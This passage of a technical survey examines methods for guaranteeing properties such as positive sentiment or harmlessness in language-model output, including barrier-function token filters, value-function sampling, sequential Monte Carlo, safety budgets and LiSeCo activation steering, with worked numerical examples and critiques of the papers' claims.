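The filter also needs at least one passing token at every step. This requirement is part of the control-theory definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which calls $h$ a discrete-time control barrier function only if every safe state has an available input that satisfies the condition. Engineers can often show this for a car from the strength of its brakes. Nobody has shown it for a sentiment classifier and a vocabulary, so calling $h$ a barrier function here is an assumption.

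The assumption can fail even when every earlier token passed. Suppose, using invented scores, that "The soup is" scores 0.50, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and the vocabulary consists of "not", "good" and "bad". The model draws "not", which lowers the score to 0.42. That is above the limit of 0.40, so the filter allows it. The next score has to be at least 0.336, but "The soup is not good" scores −0.60, "The soup is not bad" scores 0.30, and "The soup is not not" scores 0.05. The filter therefore blocks all three tokens, even though "The soup is not bad" is a mild compliment, and $Z$ is zero, so there is no distribution to draw the next token from.

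With $\gamma = 0$, "bad" would have passed. A lower $\gamma$ makes this kind of dead end rarer, but it also lets the score drift toward zero, where more of the possible next tokens would make it negative.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and at least one will nearly always pass the filter, but it may make no sense in context. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a programming example in which a filter allows only function names that exist. The model had written `matrix_` and gave a probability of 99.59% to `rank`, which was invalid at that point. The filter then had to choose from the remaining 0.41%, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 5.5 nats for a single token.

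Miyaoka and Inoue's algorithm makes the requirement harder to meet than necessary. It searches until it finds 30 passing tokens, so it can run out of vocabulary after finding 29, even though 29 would have been enough. The published steps don't cover this case.

Filters for formal languages such as JSON mostly avoid dead ends because, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes, they block any token after which no valid completion exists. They can still get stuck when length is limited. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which covers turning sentences into formal graphs, describes a valid prefix whose shortest completion is longer than the space left. A sentiment score, however, rates only the text so far, so a filter that relies on it can't distinguish tokens that lead to a dead end from those that don't.

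Checking tokens in blocks helps with some traps. In the soup example, a two-token filter would compare "The soup is not bad" with the original score of 0.50 instead of 0.42. The limit would be 0.40, so this block would still fail. But the filter would not have accepted "not" on its own, and "good" followed by a second passing word would still be available. The filter still can't detect a trap beyond the end of the block.

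Another option is to tolerate some failures by requiring each step to meet the condition only with a probability of at least $\delta$. Miyaoka and Inoue don't work out the resulting filter, but it is simple. If the passing tokens already have a total probability of at least $\delta$, nothing changes. Otherwise, the filter scales their total probability up to $\delta$ and that of the failing tokens down to $1 - \delta$. In the three-token example with $\delta = 0.9$, the probabilities become 0.643 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.257 for C. The KL divergence from the original distribution drops from 0.357 to 0.116 nats, so a small tolerance can make the filter change the distribution much less. It doesn't solve the problem of dead ends, because no positive $\delta$ can be met if no token passes.

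If all the candidate tokens drawn fail, the simplest choice is to use the one with the highest score, as Einbinder and colleagues do. Generation then continues without the guarantee.

### Scoring where the text is heading

Many of these difficulties come from using a classifier of finished texts on fragments. Einbinder and colleagues replace its score with the value of the prefix, $V(x)$, which is the probability that the *finished* text will be acceptable if the model continues the prefix on its own. They allow a token only if $V(x \oplus t) \ge c$ for a fixed threshold $c$. The rest of the filter is the same as Miyaoka and Inoue's, including the proof that deleting and rescaling is the smallest change at each step. Einbinder and colleagues use the filter for harmlessness, but it would also work for sentiment. It could then allow "You are clumsy", provided the model often goes on to say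 something kind.

If $V$ were exact, there would be no dead ends. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$V(x) = \sum_t P[t]\, V(x \oplus t)$$

An average can't be higher than all the numbers in it, so if the prefix has a value of at least $c$, at least one next token does too. The only requirement is that the prompt starts at $c$ or above. A sentiment classifier's score doesn't guarantee such a token, which is why the soup example could go wrong.

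An exact $V$ would also make every finished text acceptable, whatever the threshold. The outcome is settled once the text ends, so $V$ is then 0 or 1, and a text that passes the last check must have $V = 1$.

A low threshold has the further advantage of leaving most good texts alone. Einbinder and colleagues bound the share of acceptable texts that the filter would disturb. If the model's replies are acceptable with the same probability $p$ for every prompt, the bound is

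$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is about 11% for $c = 0.5$ and about 3% for $c = 0.2$.

$V$ is unknown in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small network that takes the model's activations as input. The estimate may not obey the averaging rule, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. They therefore set the threshold using a separate sample of safe replies, which restores control over the share of safe replies disturbed but not the guarantee about the finished text.

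On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84%, 76% and 86% to 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%. With an exact value function and no fallback, all three would have reached 100%. The thresholds were also fairly aggressive and allowed the filter to interfere with 45%, 85% and 65% of replies that would have been safe anyway. Llama 3.1 8B both judged harmlessness and labeled the training data for the value estimate, so the estimate was trained to predict that particular model's judgments.

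### Going back

All of these filters treat each token as final. A system that can delete what it has written can also get out of a dead end by removing the tokens that led to it.

*AdapTrack* does this for code. When the filter has blocked nearly everything the model was likely to write, as after `matrix_`, the method may go back and reconsider `matrix` itself. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety. A guard model monitors the reply while a buffer holds back the latest tokens, and if the guard detects a problem, the system discards those tokens and generates new ones. The reader never sees the discarded tokens, so the system has to keep only the text it releases safe.

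If a prompt pushes the model strongly toward a harmful reply, deleting the last few words puts it back in almost the same position, and it may do the same thing again. *RBCBF*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses more carefully how far to go back. It treats a violation at the end of a text as the result of risk that built up along the way, and uses the accumulated risk to find the prefix where the text turned decisively toward the violation. It then writes again from that point, correcting the next-token probabilities to take several rules into account at once. This correction acts as a barrier, meant to keep the text from returning to a violation after the rollback.

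In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), *RBCBF* produced fewer harmful replies than earlier rollback methods and other filters that work during generation. It also made repeat violations substantially rarer. These lower rates don't guarantee that the text will never cross the limit.

Rollback alone can't provide such a floor, because a system might keep retrying forever. It needs a safe output to release when it stops retrying. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* solves this for formal graphs. Before writing anything, the program finds a complete output, checks that it is valid, and keeps it in reserve. It departs from this reserve only when the model scores a different token higher and the program has found a valid completion that uses that token. That completion then becomes the new reserve. If the program finds no better completion,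 it can always finish with the one it has.

The same approach could work for sentiment. A controller could keep a complete positive ending in reserve at all times, and the classifier would only have to score finished texts, which is what its makers trained it to do. The text could then begin with "You are clumsy" and still end as a compliment. This would take a lot of computation, since the controller would have to write and score a whole new ending each time the text departed from the reserved one. It would also need one acceptable ending to start with. The method would guarantee the score of the finished text, but not the scores of its prefixes.

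## Sampling from the texts that have the property

Suppose a model writes a million replies to one prompt, and an operator discards every reply that isn't positive. The remaining replies keep their relative frequencies, so one that the model wrote twice as often as another is still twice as common. This is the ideal result when only the finished text has to be positive. A good controller would produce such replies directly instead of discarding most of what it writes.

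Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the finished text $y$, and let $P(\text{property})$ be the total probability of all texts with the property. The ideal is the model's own distribution conditioned on the property:

$$p^*(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y)}{P(\text{property})} & \text{if } y \text{ has the property} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A controller that samples from $p^*$ always produces positive text. It also doesn't make cheerful hashtags more common than they already are among the model's own positive texts.

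*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) uses a relaxed version of this target for sentiment. It multiplies $p(y)$ by a scorer's estimate of the probability that the text has the desired sentiment. If positive sentiment is the goal, a text with a 30% score keeps 30% of its weight instead of being excluded, so even a perfect sampler would sometimes produce it.

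### The least possible cost

Many distributions contain only positive texts. For any such distribution $Q$, the KL divergence from the model splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, p] = \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{property})} + D_{KL}[Q \,\|\, p^*]$$

This follows from replacing $p(y)$ with $p^*(y)\,P(\text{property})$ inside the logarithm. The first term is the same for every $Q$. The second is never negative and is zero only when $Q = p^*$. So $p^*$ changes the model less than any other distribution that guarantees the property, and the smallest possible change is $\ln(1/P(\text{property}))$. That is 0.105 nats if 90% of the model's texts are already positive, 0.693 nats if half are, and 4.6 nats if only 1% are.

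### The rule for the next token

To sample from $p^*$ as the text grows, the controller needs a rule for single tokens. The rule uses $V(x)$, the chance of a successful ending that Einbinder and colleagues compare with a threshold. By the definition of conditional probability, the next token should follow

$$p^*(t \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\,\frac{V(x \oplus t)}{V(x)}$$

Each token's probability is multiplied by the factor by which that token changes the chance of a positive ending, so a token that doubles the chance becomes twice as likely. The new probabilities sum to one because $V(x)$ is the average of the values one token later. When the probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, each $V$ in a numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator, which is 1 for a positive text, and the first denominator, which is $P(\text{property})$. A positive text $y$ therefore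 has probability $p(y)/P(\text{property})$, which is its probability under the original model given that the text has the property.

The same rule solves a standard control problem. The state is the prefix, and the control input is the distribution $q$ from which the controller draws the next token. Each step costs the KL divergence of $q$ from the model's distribution, and a text that ends without the property costs infinitely much. If $J(x)$ is the least expected cost from $x$ onward, then

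$$J(x) = \min_q \Big\{ D_{KL}\big[q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big] + \sum_t q(t)\, J(x \oplus t) \Big\}$$

The best $q(t)$ is proportional to $p(t \mid x)\,e^{-J(x \oplus t)}$. Substituting it back gives $e^{-J(x)} = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, e^{-J(x \oplus t)}$, which is the averaging rule for $V$. Like $V$, $e^{-J}$ is 1 after a positive text and 0 after any other, so $J(x) = \ln(1/V(x))$. The controller is therefore a feedback controller, and $V(x)$ determines how much control the current prefix $x$ still requires.

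A softer version of the problem replaces the infinite penalty with a reward $r(y)$ and maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual goal of post-training. The solution is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ favors the reward more strongly, but a text with a poor reward keeps some probability at any $\beta$ above zero, so this version doesn't guarantee the property.

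### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens. The model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. It then writes a positive ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so half of its texts are positive.

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Positive texts | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Exact rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.693 |
| Filter on the last token only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 1.204 |

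The exact rule picks A with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1$. The filter leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged and then blocks the negative endings. After A it has to remove 90% of the model's probability, which produces a divergence from the model of $\ln 10 = 2.303$ nats. After B the divergence is only 0.105 nats, so the average is 1.204 nats, compared with $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for the exact rule. Both controllers guarantee a positive text, but the filter still picks A half the time, even though the model seldom reaches a positive ending from there. The difference of 0.511 nats is the second part of the formula above, the filter's divergence from $p^*$.

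The distortion can be much worse. In an example from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), the filter produces one of two valid texts 90% of the time, although its correct share is 8.3%. The paper corrects this by weighting each text by the share of the model's probability that the filter kept at each step. In this example, the weights are 0.1 for texts that start with A and 0.9 for those that start with B. A program that generates many filtered texts and picks one according to these weights approaches the right proportions.

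### Drawing whole texts until one passes

The exact rule needs $V$, which nobody can compute for a real model because that would mean adding up the outcomes of every possible continuation. The simplest method, *rejection sampling*, doesn't need $V$. It lets the model write a whole text, scores it, and starts again if the text fails. The first text that passes is an exact sample from $p^*$.

Sampling until a text has the property takes $1/P(\text{property})$ attempts on average. This number equals $e$ raised to the smallest KL divergence from the original model that guarantees the property, so the computation grows exponentially with that divergence. If 10% of replies are positive, the average is ten attempts, which is practical, but a property that one text in a million has takes a million attempts. The operator must limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success,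 there is still a 1% chance that none of 44 attempts passes, and the system must then decline or use a fallback reply.

Rohatgi and colleagues compare rejecting whole texts with rejecting single tokens using an exact $V$. Suppose that at each of 30 steps, half of the model's probability is on tokens that ruin the text. Only about one complete text in a billion survives, so rejecting whole texts takes about a billion tries on average. With the exact $V$, a program can reject a bad token immediately, so it needs about two tries per token, or 60 in total. This is why so much research goes into estimating $V$.

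### Learning to predict the ending

FUDGE, from 2021, and the later Controlled Decoding learn $V$ from the model's own texts. As Rohatgi and colleagues describe this approach, a program lets the model finish many texts, scores each one, and trains a predictor to estimate the final score from the prefix. Training minimizes the squared error

$$\big(\hat V(\text{prefix}) - \text{score of the finished text}\big)^2$$

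The best prediction of a result that is either 0 or 1 is its average, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor, $\hat V$ would equal $V$. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, list other ways to learn $V$. One is to train the predictor to satisfy the averaging rule from each token to the next. Another is to train a classifier to distinguish prefixes of successful texts from ordinary prefixes, since the ratio of their frequencies is proportional to $V$.

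The controller then uses $\hat V$ in the exact rule as if it were correct, and small errors can add up. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes a, b and c at random, where the required property is that the text contains no c. The correct controller writes a and b equally often. If $\hat V$ is 10% too high after every a, the controller writes a about 52.4% of the time. This bias would be hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it produces about 5,240 a's, while the correct controller would rarely write more than 5,100 or fewer than 4,900. The controller still never writes c, because $\hat V$ is zero for any text containing c, but as the texts get longer they look less like samples from $p^*$.

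A second example from the same paper is more worrying for sentiment. Suppose $\hat V$ is accurate but one token late, so that its value reflects each token only after the next one has been generated. It then gives every candidate for the next token the same value, and the controller has no effect. Sentiment classifiers may well have this problem with a word such as "not", whose effect depends on what follows.

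Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest relative error with which $\hat V$ violates the averaging rule. Zhu and Lu prove that after $k$ tokens, the controller's distribution differs from its target by at most $2k\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the target contains only positive texts, the controlled text is therefore positive with a probability of at least $1 - 2k\varepsilon$. For 30 tokens, this lower bound is 94% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and 40% if it is 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the lower bound is negative and so gives no guarantee.

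### Many partial texts at once

*Sequential Monte Carlo* reduces these errors by writing many texts side by side. Engineers have long used it, under the name of particle filtering, to estimate where a robot is from noisy measurements. For language models, each "particle" is a partial text. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyze a version that repeats three steps for every token:

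1. The model extends each of the $N$ partial texts by one token.
2. Each text gets the weight $\hat V(\text{new prefix})/\hat V(\text{old prefix})$.
3. The program draws $N$ texts from this group in proportion to their weights. It copies promising texts and drops poor ones.

At the end, the method picks one of the finished texts. In the two-token example, suppose five of ten partial texts start with A and five with B. The weights are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for A and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for B. After the third step, on average, one text starts with A and nine start with B, the same proportions as in $p^*$.

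The model won't always split them five and five. If all the texts start with A, the program can only copy texts that start with A. Averaged over all possible splits, the chance that a text drawn in the first round starts with A is 30% with two texts, 17% with four and 12% with ten, compared with the correct 10%. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the method to small models, calls such an estimate consistent but biased, meaning that it is wrong for any finite number of texts but approaches the truth as the number grows.

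The program could also finish all the texts before weighting them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that this wastes computation on texts that were clearly failing early on, and that a good approximation can require a number of texts exponential in the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one the program samples from. Rejection sampling has the same problem, which resampling during generation is meant to avoid.

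The method depends heavily on its intermediate targets, which *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes as distributions that gradually approach the final one. An estimate of $V$ used to define these targets is called a "twist". According to *Sampling for Quality* (2026), a 2024 method with learned twists was tested on reviews with a required sentiment, while the paper's own method puts the reward directly into the target and needs no training. Ahmed and colleagues object that sequential Monte Carlo needs many samples and that copying leaves little variety among them.

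### Estimating the future from a gradient

Ahmed and colleagues estimate $V$ with one rough continuation for each candidate token. A separate model, ModernBERT, quickly fills in the rest of the text. The classifier scores the result and also supplies a gradient, which predicts how the score would change if the words were slightly different. From the words that would fit at each position, the program works out an average of the similar texts the model might have written. If $s$ is the rough continuation and $\bar e$ the average of a text's word vectors, the estimate is

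$$\hat V = \phi(s) + \nabla\phi(s) \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[\bar e] - \bar e(s)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the classifier's score. The formula approximates the classifier as linear near $s$ and treats the words at different positions as independent. The calculation is exact for this simplified model, but no theorem bounds how far the simplified model is from the real one.

In the sentiment experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on movie reviews continued each of 600 openings ten times. The openings were two to eight words long, and half came from negative reviews.

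| Method | Average positive score | Lowest of ten scores, averaged over openings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.1 | 12.8 |
| Beam search | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| Best-of-$N$ | 60.7 | 15.2 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 93.1 | 84.5 |

The improvement over ordinary sampling is large, even for the worst continuation. The comparison with best-of-$N$ is less clear, because the paper's text gives that method a lowest score of 70.8, not 15.2, which would cut the lead from 69 points to about 14.

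The abstract reports that texts satisfy the constraint with a probability above 95%. For sentiment, the average score is slightly below that. The paper also reports a "sentiment probability" of 100%, but ordinary sampling already reaches 95.5% on this measure. A baseline that high makes sense only if an opening counts when at least one of its ten continuations is sufficiently positive. The same classifier guided the model and judged the results, so the scores mainly show that the controller can produce text that this classifier scores highly.

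The results on toxicity are stronger. Llama 3.2 1B continued 400 openings ten times each. With ordinary sampling, 37.25% of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. Best-of-$N$ lowered this to 2.75% and the gradient method to 0.25%, or one opening. When the goal was to *produce* toxic text, best-of-$N$ succeeded on only 62.5% of the openings and the gradient method on 93.75%. Choosing among finished texts works poorly when the model rarely writes a suitable one, as expected from the $1/P(\text{property})$ rule.

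### Revising a whole draft

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) applies feedback to complete drafts. The model writes a first draft, and the program uses the classifier's gradient to choose a suggested replacement for each token. The resulting sequence may be very positive but need not make sense. The model then writes the text again from the start, with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from that of the suggested token at the same position. In the sentiment test, the program did this 20 times and returned the draft with the best score.

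This method searches for a good text rather than sampling from $p^*$. Its mathematical target rewards a positive sequence of suggestions, but the text itself only has to be likely given those suggestions. The program also takes the highest-scoring token at each position instead of drawing one at random. The method therefore guarantees neither the property nor the smallest change to the model.

Its evaluation is better than most because it used three classifiers. The internal one, trained on Yelp reviews, guided the model's output. The second was trained on the same reviews but with different word vectors, and the third on SST-2, a collection of sentences from movie reviews. The model continued short openings such as "The chicken" by 12, 20 or 50 tokens. The numbers are average probabilities of positive sentiment.

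| Method | Internal classifier | Second Yelp classifier | SST-2 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 |
| MuCOLA | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 |
| LM-Steer | none | 0.900 | 0.948 |
| Discrete auto-regressive biasing | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 |

COLD, MuCOLA and BOLT are earlier methods that also follow a classifier's gradient. LM-Steer instead uses SST-2 to learn a fixed change to the word vectors. Pynadath and Zhang report that their method leads on all three classifiers, but LM-Steer is ahead on the second by less than the margin of error. LM-Steer's text is much less natural.

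The drop from 0.992 to 0.894 matters more for a guarantee. Both classifiers learned the same task from the same reviews, but the average chance of a text being non-positive rises from under 1% to over 10% when the other classifier scores the texts instead of the one that guided the writing. BOLT's score drops even more. A result scored only by the guiding classifier, like the 93.1 of Ahmed and colleagues, is therefore probably higher than it would be with a different evaluator.

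### A safety budget as part of the state

Some properties concern the total amount of something in a text. A review might be allowed a little criticism, for instance, but not a lot. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, handle such limits by adding the remaining budget to the state. The controller starts with a budget $d$, and each token has a cost $c_k$ of zero or more. The budget then changes according to

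$$z_{k+1} = \frac{z_k - c_k}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, and is not the same quantity as the $\gamma$ in the barrier condition. With $\gamma = 1$ and a budget of 10, two tokens that cost 3 and 4 leave 3, so a further token that costs 4 would exceed the budget. Because costs are never negative, later tokens can't increase the remaining budget. A budget would allow "You are clumsy" if the insult's cost is low enough, but the compliment that follows wouldn't offset that cost.

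The method makes the cost of the whole task infinite once the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal controller with a finite expected cost stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one, because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem assumes that a controller with a finite cost exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. If some complete reply, such as a polite refusal, has zero cost, a safe controller exists, but a program still has to choose that reply.

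Their practical system, InferenceGuard, replaces infinity with a large number. It samples several short continuations, keeps the best ones, and repeats. A small network uses the model's activations and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished reply will stay within budget. On a set of safety test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, within a budget of 10, and 100% of replies from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had it. The failures with Alpaca, about 9% of replies, don't contradict the theorem, because it applies to the optimal controller and not to the system tested.

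Ji and colleagues also added the budget to two methods that choose one token at a time, but it didn't help. The budget had no influence until it ran out, and by then it was too late to fix the text. This is the dead-end problem again, and it suggests that a budget is useful only when combined with some way of looking ahead.

### Guarantees without infinite samples

All these guarantees arguably hold only for an ideal that no program reaches. The exact rule needs the true $V$, sequential Monte Carlo is correct only in the limit of infinitely many texts, and the budget theorem applies to an optimal controller. A real system has an estimated $V$ and perhaps 32 partial texts.

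The objection is weaker for the property than for the distribution. A system can score the finished text and release it only if it passes. Every released text then has the property according to the scorer, however bad $\hat V$ is. With a bad estimate, the system more often fails to answer, and its answers are further from $p^*$. This argument doesn't work if the system must always answer and has no safe reply to fall back on.

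For the distribution, recent theorems state how many partial texts are enough. Zhu and Lu assume that $\hat V$ never changes by more than a factor $L$ in one step and violates the averaging rule by at most $\varepsilon$. To come within $\delta$ of the target after $K$ tokens, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{L^6 K (1+\varepsilon)^{6(K-1)}}{2\delta}$$

For 30 tokens, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives about 11,000 texts if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, 54,000 if it is 1%, and 150 billion if it is 10%. The number stays manageable only if the error shrinks as texts get longer, roughly as $1/K$. Zhu and Lu also prove that, in the worst case, the work of any method that can only sample from the model and evaluate $\hat V$ grows at least like $(1+\varepsilon)^{2K/3}$, so the problem isn't specific to sequential Monte Carlo. The assumption about $L$ also rules out scores of exactly zero, so the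 theorem covers targets that make negative texts rare, but not the strict $p^*$ that excludes them.

Golowich and colleagues prove a bound that requires $\hat V$ to be accurate only on average, but it is too loose to certify a practical system. In one of their tests, with 32 partial texts of 64 tokens, the bound on the error is greater than one, which any method satisfies. They also show that even when $V$ is exact, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of texts that grows like the square root of the length, whereas the exact rule needs only one. This happens because partial texts compete in the third step. They instead accept or reject each extension on its own, with a probability proportional to $\hat V(\text{new prefix})/\hat V(\text{old prefix})$, so a single text is enough when $V$ is exact.

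Deleting tokens can also stop errors from adding up. Rohatgi and colleagues let the program move at random through the tree of possible texts. From a given prefix, it may add a token, with a weight of $p(t \mid x)\hat V(x \oplus t)$, or delete the last one, with a weight of $\hat V(x)$. If $\hat V$ is too high for some prefix, the program enters that prefix too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two errors cancel. As long as the score of the finished text is exact, the finished texts approach the right distribution even if every estimate for an unfinished text is off by a factor of two. The number of steps needed to finish a text grows roughly with the cube of its length, though a refinement can reduce this to the square.

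They tested this by having a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, write valid test cases for a Python function. Their backtracking method and the token-by-token rule used the same learned $\hat V$, and they compared only valid outputs. On their measure, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with backtracking and 92 with the token-by-token rule. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of data that their test cases used.

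In a controlled test by Golowich and colleagues with a known $V$, a more accurate $\hat V$ brought the samples closer to the target, as the theory predicts. On math problems, however, estimates that were less accurate by the theory's measure often led to more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that these sharper estimates were better at eliminating wrong solutions, even though they also eliminated some correct ones. That loss doesn't matter to someone who needs just one correct answer. The same may be true for someone who needs just one positive review, so the controller that most reliably produces positive texts may not be the one that stays closest to $p^*$.

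## Keeping internal activations inside an allowed region

A controller can also act earlier, on the activations from which the model computes its token probabilities. LiSeCo, the method of Cheng and Amo Alonso, keeps these activations inside a region that a probe associates with acceptable text. It adds almost no running time because it doesn't test candidate tokens or write trial continuations. However, it guarantees only that the activations stay in this region, not that the text is acceptable.

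### Turning a score into a region

LiSeCo first has to learn how sentiment shows up in the activations. Cheng and Amo Alonso collected 30,000 film reviews, tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews. They scored each text with the Twitter classifier that Miyaoka and Inoue also use, but kept only its probability for "negative". They then ran each text through the language model and recorded the last token's activation, because only the last token has access to the whole text. For each layer $t$, they trained a linear probe to predict the classifier's score from this activation:

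$$f_t(x) = \sigma(w_t \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $w_t$ is a vector of learned weights, one for each entry of $x$. The weighted sum $w_t \cdot x$ is the probe's *reading*, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. Training took about two minutes per layer, and toxicity probes for Llama still worked reasonably well with 250 training texts instead of 24,000.

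The user chooses a range of allowed scores, from $\alpha^{\min}$ to $\alpha^{\max}$. Since $\sigma$ always rises with the reading, a limit of $\alpha$ on the score is the same as a limit of $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ on the reading. All activations with the same reading lie on a flat surface perpendicular to $w_t$. A single limit cuts the space of activations in two, and two limits allow only the slab between two parallel surfaces. Some other methods learn regions with curved boundaries.

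The probe learns to score text that the model has already read, but the controller uses the probe to influence what the model will write next. The two can differ in sentiment. For example, "You are clumsy, but" is negative, although the text that follows probably won't be.

### The smallest correction

Let $\theta_t$ be the vector that the controller adds after layer $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of layers it controls. The full problem is to meet the limits at all these layers with the smallest total correction:

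$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\{\theta_t\}} \quad & \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \|\theta_t\|^2 \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \alpha^{\min} \le \sigma\big(w_t \cdot (x_t + \theta_t)\big) \le \alpha^{\max} \quad \text{for every } t \in \mathcal{T} \\
& x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(x_t + \theta_t), \qquad x_0 = E(s)
\end{aligned}$$

Under the second constraint, each layer $\ell_{t+1}$ acts on the corrected output of the layer before it (with $\theta_t = 0$ at uncontrolled layers). $E(s)$ is the model's initial representation of the prefix $s$. The sum is a proxy for fluency, assuming that small changes to the activations keep the text close to what the model would have produced without them.

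The layers have to be planned together, because a slightly larger correction at layer 9 might make those at layers 10 to 30 unnecessary. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts from the last layer and works backward. But a language model's layers are too irregular for this to give a formula. The controller would have to compute gradients through the model for every token, and even then it might miss the best solution. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore solve a separate problem at each layer:

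$$\min_{\theta_t} \|\theta_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha^{\min} \le \sigma\big(w_t \cdot (x_t + \theta_t)\big) \le \alpha^{\max}$$

The corrections may now be larger in total than necessary, but every controlled layer still meets its limits.

This smaller problem has an exact solution. Only the part of a correction that lies along $w_t$ changes the reading, so the shortest correction points along $w_t$ and goes just far enough to reach the limit. If the score is beyond a limit $\alpha$, the solution is

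$$\theta_t^* = \frac{\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - w_t \cdot x_t}{\|w_t\|^2}\, w_t$$

and if the score is already in the range, $\theta_t^* = 0$.

For example, suppose that $\|w_t\|^2 = 4$, the reading is 2, and the limit on negativity is 0.1. The probe's probability is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, which is too high. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to a reading of $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.197$, so the controller adds $(-2.197 - 2)/4 = -1.049$ times the probe vector. This changes the reading by $-1.049 \times 4 = -4.197$, to −2.197, and the probability is now exactly 0.1. (The proof in the paper's appendix prints $\sigma(\alpha)$ in place of $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. That version would add only −0.369 times the vector and leave the probability at 0.63.)

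The next table compares LiSeCo with a constant push that always adds −1.049 times the same vector.

| Original reading | Original probability | After LiSeCo | After the constant push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.0007 |

The constant push is too weak for the first activation and changes the third unnecessarily. LiSeCo is a feedback method because it computes each correction from the current reading. It uses only the reading at the layer it is correcting, whereas some later controllers combine errors from several layers.

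### What the guarantee covers

The controller guarantees that, right after each correction, the probe's reading of the newest token's activation is in the chosen range. This holds by construction, because the formula comes from solving for a correction that puts the reading at the limit. What it implies about sentiment depends entirely on the probe, because the proof doesn't assume that the probe is accurate. If $w_t$ were a random vector, the controller would keep that vector's reading in range just as reliably.

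A 2024 workshop abstract for the method, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, called the intervention "guaranteed (in-probability)" to avoid regions corresponding to undesired meanings. The current version drops the reference to probability, since the formula always works, and defines the region by the probe's score. The new guarantee is stronger but applies only to that score. The paper still says that the solution "ensures outputs fall within a target attribute range", which the theorem doesn't show.

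According to an appendix, the guarantee would extend to the text if, for every possible activation, the probe's score equaled the score of the output that the remaining layers produce. The probe would then accept exactly the activations that lead to an acceptable output. This condition is very strong because the probe gives the same score to all activations on a flat surface, so the remaining layers and the scorer together would have to do the same, everywhere in the space. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

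Their own tests suggest that the condition fails even for a text's language, which the probes identified with nearly 100% accuracy at most layers. If one layer's probe met the condition, correcting that layer alone would be enough. When they steered Llama from English to Spanish, the average probability that a text was Spanish was 0.437 with only the first layer corrected, 0.783 with only the middle one, and 0.400 with only the last. It rose to 0.987 when they corrected every layer from about the eighth onward. Correcting only the first or last layer probably had no effect, since about half the prompts were already in Spanish.

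### Tests on sentiment and toxicity

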